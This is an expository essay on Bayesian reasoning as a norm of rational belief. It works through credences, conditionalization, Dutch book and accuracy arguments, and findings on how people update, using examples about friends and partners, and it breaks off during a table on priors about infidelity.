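# Bayesian reasoning as a standard of rational belief, and its limits in personal relationships

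## What Bayesian reasoning asks of a believer

Bayesian reasoning is a way of handling uncertainty in which a person holds beliefs to a greater or lesser degree, treats those degrees as probabilities, and revises them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English minister and mathematician. Statisticians use it to analyse data. Many philosophers take it as the standard of rational belief on any subject, and so do the writers, mostly online, who call themselves rationalists and recommend it for ordinary life.

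The Bayesian standard applies to beliefs about any subject, including friends, partners and spouses. Many people object to applying it there. They think that a good friend gives the benefit of the doubt, or that a husband who keeps a running estimate of his wife's fidelity is already doing something wrong. They may be excusing a bias or may have noticed a limit of the standard, and telling which requires knowing exactly what the standard demands.

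The physicist Sean Carroll explains Bayesian reasoning with a story in *Bayes's Theorem*, an essay for Edge. A host gives a dinner party and doesn't invite a friend who tends to mind such things. She wonders whether he is annoyed, so she texts to ask if he wants to hang out that night. Twenty minutes later he replies, "Can't, busy." Carroll gives no numbers, but adding a few invented ones is enough to show how each part of the method works.

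### Credences and the probability laws

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Suppose that before she sends the text the host thinks there are about three chances in ten that her friend is annoyed. Her credence that he is annoyed is then 0.30, or 30%. This is her prior, the credence she holds before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. (How anyone should arrive at such a figure for a particular person is a hard question, and a separate one.)

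A credence measures only how likely a person thinks something is. In *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, Michael Titelbaum groups it with belief, disbelief and certainty as attitudes that represent the world without implying any feeling about it. The host might dread a 30% chance that her friend is annoyed or hardly care about it, and her credence would be 30% either way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out simple versions of two core norms that most Bayesians accept. The first, probabilism, governs how a person's credences fit together at one time. If exactly one of a list of possibilities must be true, her credences in them must not be negative and must add up to 1. Her credence in any broader claim must equal the sum of her credences in the possibilities that make it true. Suppose a host is 20% confident that her friend is annoyed about the party and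 10% confident that he is annoyed only about something else. She must then be 30% confident that he is annoyed and 70% confident that he isn't.

These demands are weak. A host who starts at 99% for no reason satisfies probabilism as well as one who starts at 30%, as long as she gives 1% to the alternative.

### Changing a credence when evidence arrives

Conditionalization is the rule that when a person learns some evidence, her new credence in a claim should equal her old conditional credence in the claim given that evidence. A conditional credence is how confident she is in the claim supposing the evidence is true, and she can have one even if she never learns the evidence.

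Before she sends the text, the host has some idea how her friend would answer in either mood. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance he would reply "Can't, busy" if he is annoyed and a 30% chance if he is not. Together with her prior, these figures determine her credence in each of the four combinations of mood and reply.

| Possibility | Before the reply | After "Can't, busy" |
|---|---|---|
| Annoyed, replies "Can't, busy" | 0.18 | 0.46 |
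| Annoyed, replies some other way | 0.12 | 0 |
| Not annoyed, replies "Can't, busy" | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Not annoyed, replies some other way | 0.49 | 0 |

When the reply comes, she sets her credence in every possibility it rules out to zero. The remaining credences, 0.18 and 0.21, add up to 0.39, so she divides both by 0.39 to make them sum to 1. Her credence that he is annoyed is now 0.18 / 0.39, or about 46%. This is her posterior, the credence she holds after taking the evidence into account. The ratio between the two remaining possibilities is still 18 to 21, because both include the reply and so it gives her no reason to change that ratio.

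She has to count everything she learned as evidence. If her friend usually answers within a minute and in full sentences, the evidence includes the twenty-minute wait and the two-word reply, and the figures of 60% and 30% should describe all of it.

Bayes' rule packs the calculation into one line. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, with a vertical bar meaning "given":

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

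Here P(H) is the prior and P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The denominator, P(E), is the overall probability of the evidence, which is 0.6 × 0.3 for the case where he is annoyed plus 0.3 × 0.7 for the case where he is not. The formula again gives 0.18 / 0.39.

The same calculation works for any number of rival hypotheses, as long as exactly one of them is true. The host might divide "not annoyed" into two cases: he has plans that evening (20%) or he is free (50%). If he would say "Can't, busy" 90% of the time in the first case and 6% in the second, the reply is still 30% likely overall if he isn't annoyed. After reading it, she should be 46% confident that he is annoyed, 46% confident that he isn't annoyed and has plans, and 8% confident that he isn't annoyed but is avoiding her for some other reason. The finer division doesn't change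 her credence that he is annoyed, but it shows how the other 54% is split between the two explanations.

For two hypotheses there is a handier version, which uses odds:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

The first term on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The host's prior odds are 3 to 7, and the likelihood ratio of the reply is 60% over 30%, or 2. Multiplying them gives new odds of 6 to 7, a probability of about 46%. Because only the ratio matters, the reply would have changed her odds just as much if the two likelihoods had been 6% and 3% because her friend rarely phrases things that way.

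Suppose that a day later he sends a warm message, which is four times as likely if he is not annoyed as if he is. The likelihood ratio is 1/4, so the odds of 6 to 7 become 6 to 28, and her credence that he is annoyed falls to about 18%. The order makes no difference. Had the warm message come first, it would have lowered her credence from 30% to about 10%, and the curt reply would then have raised it to the same 18%. Multiplying the ratios assumes that she already took the curt reply into account when she judged how likely the warm message was. If the friend sent the warm message because he felt bad about having been short with her, she has to judge how likely the whole sequence is if he is annoyed and if he is not, rather than multiply two ratios judged separately.

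Multiplication also explains why Carroll advises against ever letting a credence reach 0 or 1. A prior of zero stays at zero whatever it is multiplied by, so a host who is certain that this friend could never be annoyed with her cannot learn otherwise by this rule. Taken strictly, the advice conflicts with standard conditionalization, which sets her credence in the evidence itself, that the reply arrived, to 1. Some Bayesians have developed more general versions of the rule that avoid the conflict.

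### Why a fair test cannot promise reassurance

Before the host sends her text, she can work out how each possible reply would change her credence. There is a 39% chance of "Can't, busy", which would raise it from 30% to 46%, and a 61% chance of some other answer, which would lower it to 0.12 / 0.61, or about 20%. The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30, the credence she started with.

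This holds for any figures, because a person's prior is always the average of her possible posteriors:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays did much to form the rationalist movement, made this a principle in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. A reference entry of the same name on LessWrong, the rationalists' main discussion site, notes that probability theorists call it the law of total expectation. The host therefore cannot expect, on average, to be reassured. She may well think a comforting answer likely, since its odds are better than three to two. But the other answer would worry her more than the comforting one would reassure her, by just enough to offset its lower probability.

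Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake with a 1631 account by Friedrich Spee, a priest who had heard the confessions of condemned witches. Spee described judges who took an evil life as proof of a woman's guilt, and a good life as proof too, since witches try to seem virtuous. They also treated both fear in prison and the lack of it as proof. A jealous or anxious person can treat a friend the same way, taking "Can't, busy" as a sign of annoyance and "I'd love to" as an effort to hide it. But if one answer raises the host's credence that the friend is annoyed, the other must lower it.

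Wishful reading breaks the rule in the opposite direction. Suppose the host would go down to 20% after a friendly answer, but would ignore "Can't, busy" and stay at 30%. Her average credence after the text would then be about 24%, lower than the 30% she started with. She can expect to feel better just by asking, so she must be misreading at least one of the answers.

Not receiving a message is also evidence. Suppose her friend was 60% likely to send the warm message if he was not annoyed and 15% likely if he was. If the day had passed without it, her credence that he was annoyed should have risen from 46% to about 65%.

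Tests are still useful. The average stays fixed only when the host calculates it from her own credences, without knowing which hypothesis is true. If her likelihoods are right, her credence that her friend is annoyed will average about 28% after the first text if he isn't, and about 36% if he is. A fair test therefore tends to move her towards the truth, though she can't have a justified expectation beforehand about which direction that will be.

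### Credence and outright belief

People seldom talk about their friends in percentages. The host will tell a colleague "He's annoyed with me" or "No, we're fine." Statements like these express outright belief, which means taking something to be so rather than assigning it a probability.

According to the threshold view, believing something outright is having a high enough credence in it. Elizabeth Jackson's *The relationship between belief and credence* (2020) distinguishes this view about what belief is from a related thesis about what people ought to believe. According to that thesis, named after John Locke, a person ought to believe something if and only if a high credence in it is rational for her. Someone could accept Locke's thesis but reject the threshold view by holding that belief and credence are distinct states that ought to match.

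The threshold view at first gives sensible results for the host. After the curt reply, she is at 46% for "annoyed" and 54% for "not annoyed", so she believes neither if the threshold is much above 50%. After the warm message, she is at 82% for "not annoyed", so she believes they aren't annoyed if the threshold is 80%, but not yet if it is 90%.

A fixed threshold tends to look arbitrary, because it is hard to say why 80% or 90% would be the right figure. Some philosophers therefore let the threshold vary with the context or the stakes. The host might then believe that all is well when she is planning a lunch, but not when she is about to ask her friend to be her child's guardian, even though her evidence and confidence are the same.

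Combining beliefs raises another difficulty. In Jackson's standard case, a lottery entrant can be 99% sure, for each of a hundred tickets, that it will lose, and also know that one of them will win. Similarly, suppose the host is 82% confident, for each of four friends, that the friend is not annoyed, and suppose their moods are unconnected. With a threshold of 80%, she believes this of each friend. But her credence that none of the four is annoyed is below a half, so she can't believe that. She has to give up either the threshold or the natural idea that someone who believes several things may also believe them all together, and philosophers have tried both.

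Some philosophers instead identify belief with a credence of 1. Others hold that belief and credence are equally basic, and that each has a role the other can't fill. A few deny that people really have beliefs, and a few deny that they really have credences. The dispute matters for personal relationships because blame, trust and loyalty seem to depend on what someone believes. Lara Buchak, whom Jackson discusses, argues that belief plays a part in praise and blame that a high credence cannot.

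### A theorem, a norm and a description

Advocates of Bayesian reasoning often conflate three claims: that Bayes' rule is a theorem, that people ought to follow it, and that they do follow it.

Bayes' theorem is beyond dispute. The probability that the friend is annoyed *and* replies "Can't, busy" is the same whichever part one takes first, so P(H | E) × P(E) equals P(E | H) × P(H), and dividing by P(E) gives the theorem. But it relates only credences that the host holds at a single time. It fixes how confident she must be, before the reply, that he is annoyed *supposing* he says he's busy. A separate norm, conditionalization, requires her to adopt that figure when the reply arrives, and this norm needs its own argument. If she held a conditional credence of 46%, read the message and jumped to 90%, she would violate conditionalization, but her credences could be coherent both before and after.

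Some Bayesians insist on distinguishing consistency among a person's credences from rules for changing them. *FAQBism* (2018), a set of questions and answers about an interpretation of quantum mechanics built on personal probabilities, contains the reminder that "Bayes' theorem is a theorem, not an axiom." The tradition it draws on starts with consistency among credences at one time and introduces guidelines for changing them much later. A Bayesian of this kind need not treat every change of mind as an application of Bayes' rule.

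Even popularisers of Bayesian reasoning disagree about whether people already use it. Carroll writes that people use the theorem "literally all the time", though perhaps incorrectly, and that the host updates implicitly when she reads the reply. Yudkowsky, in *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, holds that people do not reason this way intuitively and quickly forget the method after learning it. He supports this with a word problem about breast cancer screening. One per cent of women aged forty who attend routine screening have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. A woman with a positive result therefore has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but only about 15% of doctors get this right, and most put the figure between 70% and 80%. Restating the problem as counts of women out of 10,000 raises the share of correct answers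 to 46%. These are strong results about written problems with unfamiliar numbers, but they don't settle how well people read a friend they have known for years.

A bolder descriptive claim, the "Bayesian brain" hypothesis, is that the brain interprets the senses by something like Bayesian inference, below the level of conscious thought. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* (2025) argues that the mathematics is elegant but never properly matched the biology. *When Rituals Fail* (2025) defends a milder position, that human thinking is at least approximately Bayesian, partly because natural selection should favour minds that cope well with uncertainty. It also points out that people who firmly believe in a ritual lose only a little confidence when it fails, as a strong prior would warrant. This is weak support, because plain stubbornness would look much the same. In any case, even if people reason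 badly about their friends, it doesn't follow that they should, so the Bayesian norm doesn't depend on whether these descriptions are true.

### From Bayes to the rationalists

Bayes himself worked on a narrower problem, which was how to estimate the unknown chance of an event from the number of times it has happened and failed to happen. His friend Richard Price published the essay in 1763, two years after Bayes's death. One of its examples is a man trying to judge the ratio of blanks to prizes in a lottery by watching the draws. Historians argue over how far Bayes was a Bayesian in the modern sense, though on one reading, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his essay already contains both core norms. The idea that probability is a person's degree of belief took its modern form in the 1920s and 1930s. Maria Carla Galavotti's *The notion of subjective probability in the works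 of Ramsey and de Finetti* traces it to a paper that Frank Ramsey read to a philosophy club in Cambridge in 1926, which was published in 1931, after his early death. Bruno de Finetti reached a similar definition independently and presented it in lectures in Paris in 1935. Both men were mainly concerned with which combinations of opinions a person can consistently hold. Popular writing, much of it from the 2000s onwards, turned the rule into advice for daily life. Yudkowsky's introduction to the theorem opens by jokingly imitating a cult ("Soon you will be one of us") and then carefully teaches the arithmetic. Carroll applies the theorem to a friend's feelings as well as to the World Cup, a presidential election and theories of the early universe, and he sees no difference in kind between them.

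## Why the rule is held to bind a rational person, and the general objections

Nothing forces the host to obey any of these rules. Suppose she is 75% confident that her friend is annoyed and 30% confident that he isn't. Her credences add up to 105%, which the probability laws forbid, but she may still get through the week without noticing. Philosophers who think she has gone wrong have two main arguments. One is that her credences make a set of bets acceptable to her that together guarantee her a loss. The other is that different credences would be closer to the truth whether or not her friend is annoyed. Each argument also has a version for conditionalization, but that rule is harder to defend because it concerns how she changes her mind.

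### Bets that lose either way

The betting argument starts by linking belief to action. A person who is 75% confident in a claim should find it acceptable to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the argument with credences of 0.75 and 0.30. With those credences, the host will pay $75 for a ticket on "annoyed" and $30 for a ticket on "not annoyed".

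| | He is annoyed | He is not annoyed |
|---|---|---|
| $75 ticket on "annoyed" | +$25 | −$75 |
| $30 ticket on "not annoyed" | −$30 | +$70 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

She has spent $105 on two tickets, and exactly one of them will pay $100. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. If her credences had added up to less than 1, say 0.60 and 0.30, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her for $90 and collected $100.

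If a person's betting prices break the probability laws, some set of bets at those prices guarantees them a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that if the prices fit the laws, no finite set of bets at those prices does so. If people who obeyed the laws were equally exposed, avoiding a guaranteed loss would be a poor reason to obey them.

The argument is weak as a warning about money. The host can refuse to bet, and she may never meet a clever bookmaker. She may hate the anxiety of gambling, or think it shabby to gamble on a friend's mood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* adds the case of a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might gladly take either of two $2 bets but not both, so bets that are acceptable separately may not be acceptable together. The philosopher Alan Hájek points out that incoherent prices can also guarantee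 a gain. If the host sold both tickets at her own prices, she would gain $5 whatever happened.

Most defenders therefore treat the lost $5 as a symptom of inconsistency in how she values the bets. Frank Ramsey, who first mentioned the argument, wrote that the choices of a person with such beliefs would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". The host's two tickets are worth $100 together, but she values them at $105 when they are offered separately. She has put two prices on the same thing, which is a fault even if she never bets. This reading still assumes that her credences set her prices, and that two tickets together are worth the sum of what each is worth alone. Given those assumptions, the argument shows a defect in how she weighs her options. It has much less force against someone whose credences would not affect her choices.

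### Why a plan to overreact loses money

David Lewis extended the betting argument to conditionalization, and Paul Teller first reported Lewis's argument in print in 1973. William Talbott gives a worked example in a short supplement titled *Dutch Book Arguments*, the same title as the longer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. His figures fit the host well enough, with the stakes a hundred times larger.

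Suppose that before texting she is 20% confident that her friend is annoyed, 20% confident that he will reply "Can't, busy", and 10% confident of both. Her conditional credence that he is annoyed given that reply is 0.10 / 0.20, or 50%. Conditionalization requires her to move to 50% if the reply comes, but she expects to go to 60%. A bookmaker who knows this can offer her three bets.

1. Before the reply, she buys a ticket for $2 that pays $10 if her friend replies "Can't, busy". She is 20% confident of that reply, so $2 is her fair price.
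2. Also before the reply, she sells the bookmaker a ticket for $50 that pays him $100 if her friend is annoyed. If any other reply comes, she returns the $50 and the ticket is void. Her conditional credence is 50%, so this price is fair too.
3. If "Can't, busy" arrives, she buys an identical ticket from the bookmaker for $60, which her new credence of 60% makes fair.

| | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
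|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some other reply | −$2 | void | none | −$2 |
| "Can't, busy", and he is annoyed | +$8 | −$50 | +$40 | −$2 |
| "Can't, busy", and he is not annoyed | +$8 | +$50 | −$60 | −$2 |

The loss comes from the second and third bets. If the reply comes, she has sold a ticket for $50 and bought it back for $60, so she is down $10 whatever her friend feels. The first bet only spreads that loss so that she also loses if no such reply comes. If she planned to move to 40% instead of 60%, the bookmaker would keep the first bet and reverse the other two, so she would buy the ticket for $50 and sell it back for $40.

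The bookmaker has to know in advance what credence the person will move to. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that nobody can construct the bets against someone who has no settled way of departing from the rule. A side bet can cover the risk that a person won't follow her plan, but only if she already has a definite credence that she will. The argument therefore counts only against a policy of overreacting. It doesn't apply to a host who had no policy and jumped to 90% after reading the message. This is a large gap, because people seldom plan their overreactions to friends and spouses.

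*Conditionalization*, a chapter for a handbook of epistemology, describes a further objection. The host judges the first two bets by one set of credences and the third by another, and it is doubtful that bets which look fair at different times must also look fair together. A person who values a ticket at $50 on Monday and $60 on Tuesday may have changed her mind without contradicting herself. The response is that the host's plan is already part of her outlook on Monday, when she holds both that the curt reply would make annoyance 50% likely and that she will treat it as 60% likely.

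### Accuracy instead of money

Even a perfect betting argument would give only a practical reason for a rule about belief, and some philosophers want a reason based on truth. James Joyce offered one in 1998. The ideal credence is 1 in a true claim and 0 in a false one, so one can score a person's credences by how far they fall from the ideal. The usual score is the sum of the squared gaps, and lower is better. The table compares the host's credences with the pair obtained by subtracting half the 0.05 surplus from each.

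| Credences in "annoyed" and "not annoyed" | Score if he is annoyed | Score if he is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.30 | 0.0625 + 0.0900 = 0.1525 | 0.5625 + 0.4900 = 1.0525 |
| 0.725 and 0.275 | 0.0756 + 0.0756 = 0.1513 | 0.5256 + 0.5256 = 1.0513 |

The second pair is closer to the truth in both cases, by 0.00125 each time. If we plot the credence in "annoyed" along one axis and the credence in "not annoyed" along the other, the truth is at one of two corners, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between them. The host's point is off this line, so she can move to the nearest point on it. By Pythagoras's theorem, this brings her closer to every point on the line, including both corners. A person already on the line can't get closer to both corners, because any step towards one takes her away from the other.

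With plain distances in place of squares, both pairs score 0.55 if he is annoyed and 1.45 if he isn't, so her incoherence does the host no harm. Joyce and others therefore need a reason to prefer scores like the squared one. Philosophers favour scores that are *strictly proper*, which means that anyone with coherent credences expects her own to score better than any alternative. Plain distance fails this test because it rewards exaggeration. Someone 75% confident of a claim expects an error of 0.375 if she stays at 75% and only 0.25 if she pretends to be certain. The argument against incoherence works for every continuous, strictly proper score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* compares several attempts to derive such scores from more basic principles, two of which single out the squared score.

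The accuracy argument shows that something is wrong with an incoherent person's credences, but she also needs her evidence to decide which one to change. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson imagine someone who knows that a trick coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, and is 70% confident of heads and 60% confident of tails. Every pair of credences that scores better than hers however the coin lands gives heads something other than 70%, which ignores what she knows. She would do better to keep 70% and lower the other figure to 30%, though that pair scores worse than her original if the coin lands tails. Likewise, if the host has good evidence for 75%, she should move to 0.75 and 0.25 rather than 0.725 and 0.275.

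Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, question the premise that accuracy is the only thing that makes credences good. If other things matter too, a small guaranteed gain in accuracy might not be decisive.

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace showed in 2006 that a person with coherent credences expects to be most accurate if she plans to conditionalize. The host, for example, currently thinks that if the reply is curt, annoyance is 50% likely. Moving to 50% after a curt reply therefore has an expected squared error of 0.25, while moving to 90% has one of 0.41 (half of 0.01 plus half of 0.81). These expectations depend on her starting credences, though, and a plan that looks bad by them may still turn out well.

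Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, aimed to show something stronger, that a plan to update in any other way does worse than some alternative whatever happens. They scored the starting credences and the planned ones together. The host who plans to go to 90% gives 20% to the curt reply and 10% to the curt reply together with annoyance. Suppose we replace the 20%, 10% and planned 90% with 17.5%, 13% and 87%, and keep her other credences the same. If some other reply comes, her total error falls from 0.05 to 0.0475 (the planned figure isn't used). If the curt reply comes, it falls from 1.46 to about 1.454, whether or not he is annoyed. The replacement figures don't fit together perfectly either, but they are more accurate than hers in every case.

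Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, gave a counterexample to one of the published theorem's claims and worked towards a sound version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) restates the theorem and credits his improvement. The restated theorem still supports the main point, that if a person's starting credences and updating plan do not match, some alternative pair is more accurate whatever happens.

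It is less clear what the host may do about a mismatch. Pettigrew and Briggs compare it to buying cinema tickets on Saturday morning and selling them at a small loss that afternoon. The buyer would have been richer if she had done neither, but if she changed her mind about the film, selling was sensible. In the same way, a host who reads the reply and finds 50% absurdly low may have misjudged beforehand how her friend talks when he is annoyed. The argument shows that her old and new figures are irrational in combination, but the old one could have been the mistake. People determined to think badly of a friend can abuse this freedom by deciding after every message that their earlier judgement was naive.

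### Tidy learning and its limits

Both arguments for conditionalization assume an idealized kind of learning. The host knows in advance the full list of things she might learn. She becomes certain of one item on the list, that item is true, and her credences do not affect her friend's mood.

Philosophers have relaxed some of these conditions and can still justify the rule. Michael Rescorla noticed that the standard arguments assume that whatever a person becomes certain of is true, which most people would deny about themselves. The host might glance at her phone and become certain that her friend is busy tonight when the message said tomorrow night. Rescorla built a betting argument for the rule without this assumption, and Pettigrew (2020) did the same with an argument based on accuracy.

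Miriam Schoenfield showed in 2016 that when the things a person might learn aren't mutually exclusive and exhaustive, the best plan is to conditionalize on the fact that they received the evidence, rather than on the evidence itself. The difference matters whenever news reaches someone selectively. If a mutual acquaintance passes on complaints and never compliments, the host should ask how likely she was to hear a complaint from him in either case.

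The last condition is the hardest to give up. The accuracy argument compares credences while holding the facts fixed, but a spouse's confidence in a marriage may affect whether it lasts. Philosophers disagree about whether the argument holds in such cases.

### Explanations nobody had thought of

Conditionalization redistributes credence among possibilities that a person has already considered. Suppose the host thought of only two explanations for "Can't, busy", annoyance and another engagement, and considered them equally likely. On the bus home it occurs to her that he might be ill. Her confidence that he was annoyed should presumably fall, yet she has observed nothing new. The philosopher of science John Earman raised this as the problem of new theories, using the example of a physics student whose confidence in Newton's theory drops when she first hears of Einstein's.

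Some Bayesians reply that the rule governs only plans, so the host didn't break it, because she had no plan for a thought she hadn't had. This protects conditionalization but gives her no guidance. Abner Shimony sketched a second reply, which Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed in detail. On this view, her credences were always conditional on the explanations she had in mind, and when she thinks of a new one, she should keep the ratio between her credences in the old ones. The ratio of annoyance to engagement was 1 to 1. If she thinks illness is as likely as either, the ratios become 1 to 1 to 1, and her credence in annoyance falls from a half to a third.

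This seems right as far as it goes, but the weight she gives to illness is entirely up to her. Earman also objected that people need unconditional credences to act on, and the host now has only credences conditional on a list that may be incomplete. The decision theorists Leonard Savage and John Harsanyi accepted something close to this as normal. In their view, people usually decide by making a simplifying assumption that keeps the problem manageable. When the host decides whether to apologise, she assumes that one of her three explanations is correct, and a sensible person would remember that this is an assumption.

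A related difficulty concerns facts that a person already knows. By 1915, astronomers had known for fifty years that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. That year Einstein worked out that general relativity entailed the observed shift, and he rightly became more confident in his theory. But he was already certain of the observations, and conditionalizing on something with a credence of 1 changes nothing, so the rule seems to forbid his increase in confidence.

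The same thing happens in personal relationships. A wife has known for weeks that her husband leaves the room to take calls. One evening she remembers that her fiftieth birthday is next month, and the calls now look like good evidence that he is planning a party. Daniel Garber and others answer that a person in this position learns that the theory would account for the facts, and can conditionalize on that. But Einstein's discovery was a point of logic, and the probability laws seem to require certainty about logic from the start. The wife's case is easier, because "he would take private calls if he were planning a party" is not a truth of logic, and she could easily have failed to consider it.

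Another repair, which *Conditionalization* describes, is to start from the credences a person would have had before learning anything and apply all her evidence to those. The wife asks how likely the calls would have been with a party coming up and without one, as if she didn't yet know they had happened. This question is useful, but nobody ever held those starting credences, and she has to imagine them while knowing exactly which facts she wants to explain.

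### Evidence half heard

Standard conditionalization raises the credence in the evidence to 1. A great deal of what people learn about each other is murkier, such as a tone of voice or a remark through a closed door. Suppose the host's friend answers by voicemail on a bad line, and she comes away 70% sure that he said he was busy. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for this in 1965. She keeps her conditional credences and weights them by how sure she is of each version of the evidence:

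new P(H) = P(H | E) × new P(E) + P(H | not-E) × new P(not-E)

With the figures from the betting example, her credence that he is annoyed is 50% if he said he was busy and 12.5% if he didn't. Her new credence is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.125 × 0.3, or about 39%. If she were certain of what she heard, the rule would give 50%, as ordinary conditionalization does.

Jeffrey's rule does not constrain where the 70% comes from. It can also make the order of the evidence matter. If one hearing leaves her 70% sure and a second leaves her 40% sure, she ends at 40%, but she would end at 70% if the hearings had come in the reverse order. Jonathan Weisberg found a deeper problem, which applies closely to the voicemail. Before she listened, the quality of the line had no bearing on whether her friend was busy. Jeffrey's rule preserves that independence when her confidence in "he said he was busy" rises. So if she later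 learns that the line garbles speech, the rule does not make her less sure of what she heard, though she obviously should be.

Jason Konek offers a way round this. Once she has listened, the host can form a thought about the experience itself, roughly "it sounded like that", and be certain of it. She then asks how probable that sound would be if he had said he was busy, and how probable it would be if he had said something else, taking the line into account. This turns uncertain evidence back into ordinary evidence, but it requires her to estimate likelihoods that are hard to judge.

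### How people update

Psychologists began comparing people's judgments with Bayes' rule in the 1960s. Ward Edwards, a leader of the early work, used bags of poker chips. One bag holds 700 red and 300 blue chips, and the other holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws twelve chips, putting each one back, and gets eight red and four blue. Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 in favour of the mostly red bag, and each blue chip cancels one red. Four reds remain, so the odds are about 30 to 1 that the bag is the mostly red one, a probability of 97%. Edwards found that people typically answered between 70% and 80%. He called this conservatism, because they revised their estimates in the right direction but not nearly far enough.

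In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew attention to a different mistake, neglect of the base rate (how often something occurs in the relevant group). In one of their problems, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. The chance that she is right is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17), or 41%. The most common answer was 80%, which is the witness's reliability and ignores the proportions of cabs. The doctors who overestimated the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram made much the same error.

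These results seem to conflict partly because of the problems used. Conservative people stay too close to their prior, while people who neglect base rates ignore theirs. But Edwards's bags began at 50-50, so ignoring the prior would not have caused an error.

Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler proposed a further explanation in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2025). They suggested that people know which way to revise a belief but are unsure how far, and so respond too uniformly to evidence of different strengths. In abstract experiments, a more naturalistic experiment, sports betting prices and financial market prices, they found that people made too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. They did not test this between friends, but if the pattern holds there, the host risks making too much of a curt text and then too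 little of strong evidence that ought to change her mind.

These findings don't refute the norm, because psychologists need Bayes' rule, or something like it, to count 80% as a mistake in the cab problem. They do bear on how much to expect of people and how to help them. Restating the mammogram problem as counts of women roughly tripled the share of correct answers, so part of the failure came from how the problem presented the numbers. The experimenters also supplied every figure their participants needed, whereas the host has to come up with her own priors and likelihoods, and nobody can judge whether her answer is correct without first agreeing on those.

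### A standard nobody meets

The full standard is very demanding. Strictly, each credence should be a single exact number, all of a person's credences should be consistent with one another, and every truth of logic should get a credence of 1. Ten yes-or-no questions about a friend allow 1,024 combinations of answers, and twenty allow more than a million. Standard conditionalization also forbids forgetting. In one of Talbott's examples, a man is certain on the evening of 15 March 1989 that he is having spaghetti for dinner, and a year later he has no idea what he ate. He has violated the rule, but he doesn't seem irrational. Many philosophers think people can't be obliged to do what they can't do, and conclude that these norms don't apply to human beings.

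One response is to demand less. Bruno de Finetti and others allow gaps, so the host needs no credence about most matters, as long as the credences she does have could be extended to a coherent set. Others let a credence be a range, such as 20% to 40%. These changes remove the most absurd requirements, but coherence is still not easy, since a person with a few dozen credences may be unable to tell whether they fit together.

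Another response separates two senses of "ought". There ought to be no war, yet a country might be in a position where it ought to fight one because that would end all the others. The first "ought" describes how things would ideally be, and the second describes what to do as things are. Defenders say credences ought to be coherent in the first sense. The host's credences are faulty because they add up to 105%, but it doesn't follow that she should spend her evening looking for similar faults. Julia Staffel has also developed ways to measure *how* incoherent a person is, so it makes some sense to talk about getting closer to an ideal that nobody reaches.

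This seems a fair defence of calling coherence a norm. But the norm is weaker than popular advice often promises, because moving closer to the ideal in one respect can make a person's judgement worse overall. Pettigrew and Briggs discuss Susan Vineberg's case of a person who can't rid herself of an unreasonable attitude and has to choose between making her other attitudes fit it and keeping them reasonable. Suppose a jealous husband is 90% confident, on no good grounds, that his wife is unfaithful, and can't talk himself out of it. To be consistent, he would have to raise his credence that her friends are covering for her, that her explanations are false and that her kindness is guilt. Each adjustment would make his beliefs more coherent but his view of her less reasonable. He would do better to leave his other beliefs in conflict with the 90%, since they are the best evidence he has that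 it is wrong.

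## Choosing a starting probability for a particular person

A jealous husband who is 90% sure, without good grounds, that his wife is unfaithful clearly has a bad prior, but it is harder to say what a good one would be. Conditionalization turns an old credence into a new one, and the probability laws require only that his credences be consistent with one another, so neither determines what his starting probability should be.

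### A strange pair of underwear

In *The Signal and the Noise*, the election forecaster Nate Silver (2012) takes a prior from research on other couples. A woman finds a strange pair of women's underwear in a drawer and wonders whether her partner is cheating on her. Silver estimates a 50% chance that the underwear would turn up if he is cheating, because a cheating man might take more care, and a 5% chance if he isn't. The 5% covers mixed-up luggage, a trusted woman friend who stayed the night, a present he forgot to wrap, and the possibility that the underwear is his own. Silver's prior is 4%, because studies have found that about 4% of married partners cheat on their spouses in a given year.

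In 10,000 couples like this one, 400 of the men would be cheating, and the underwear would turn up in 200 of their homes. It would also turn up in 480 of the 9,600 homes where the man is faithful. The woman should therefore put the probability that her partner is cheating at 200 / 680, or 29%. The table repeats the calculation with other starting probabilities.

| Prior that he is cheating | Cheating, underwear found | Faithful, underwear found | Posterior |
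|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 495 | 9% |
| 4% | 200 | 480 | 29% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 400 | 71% |

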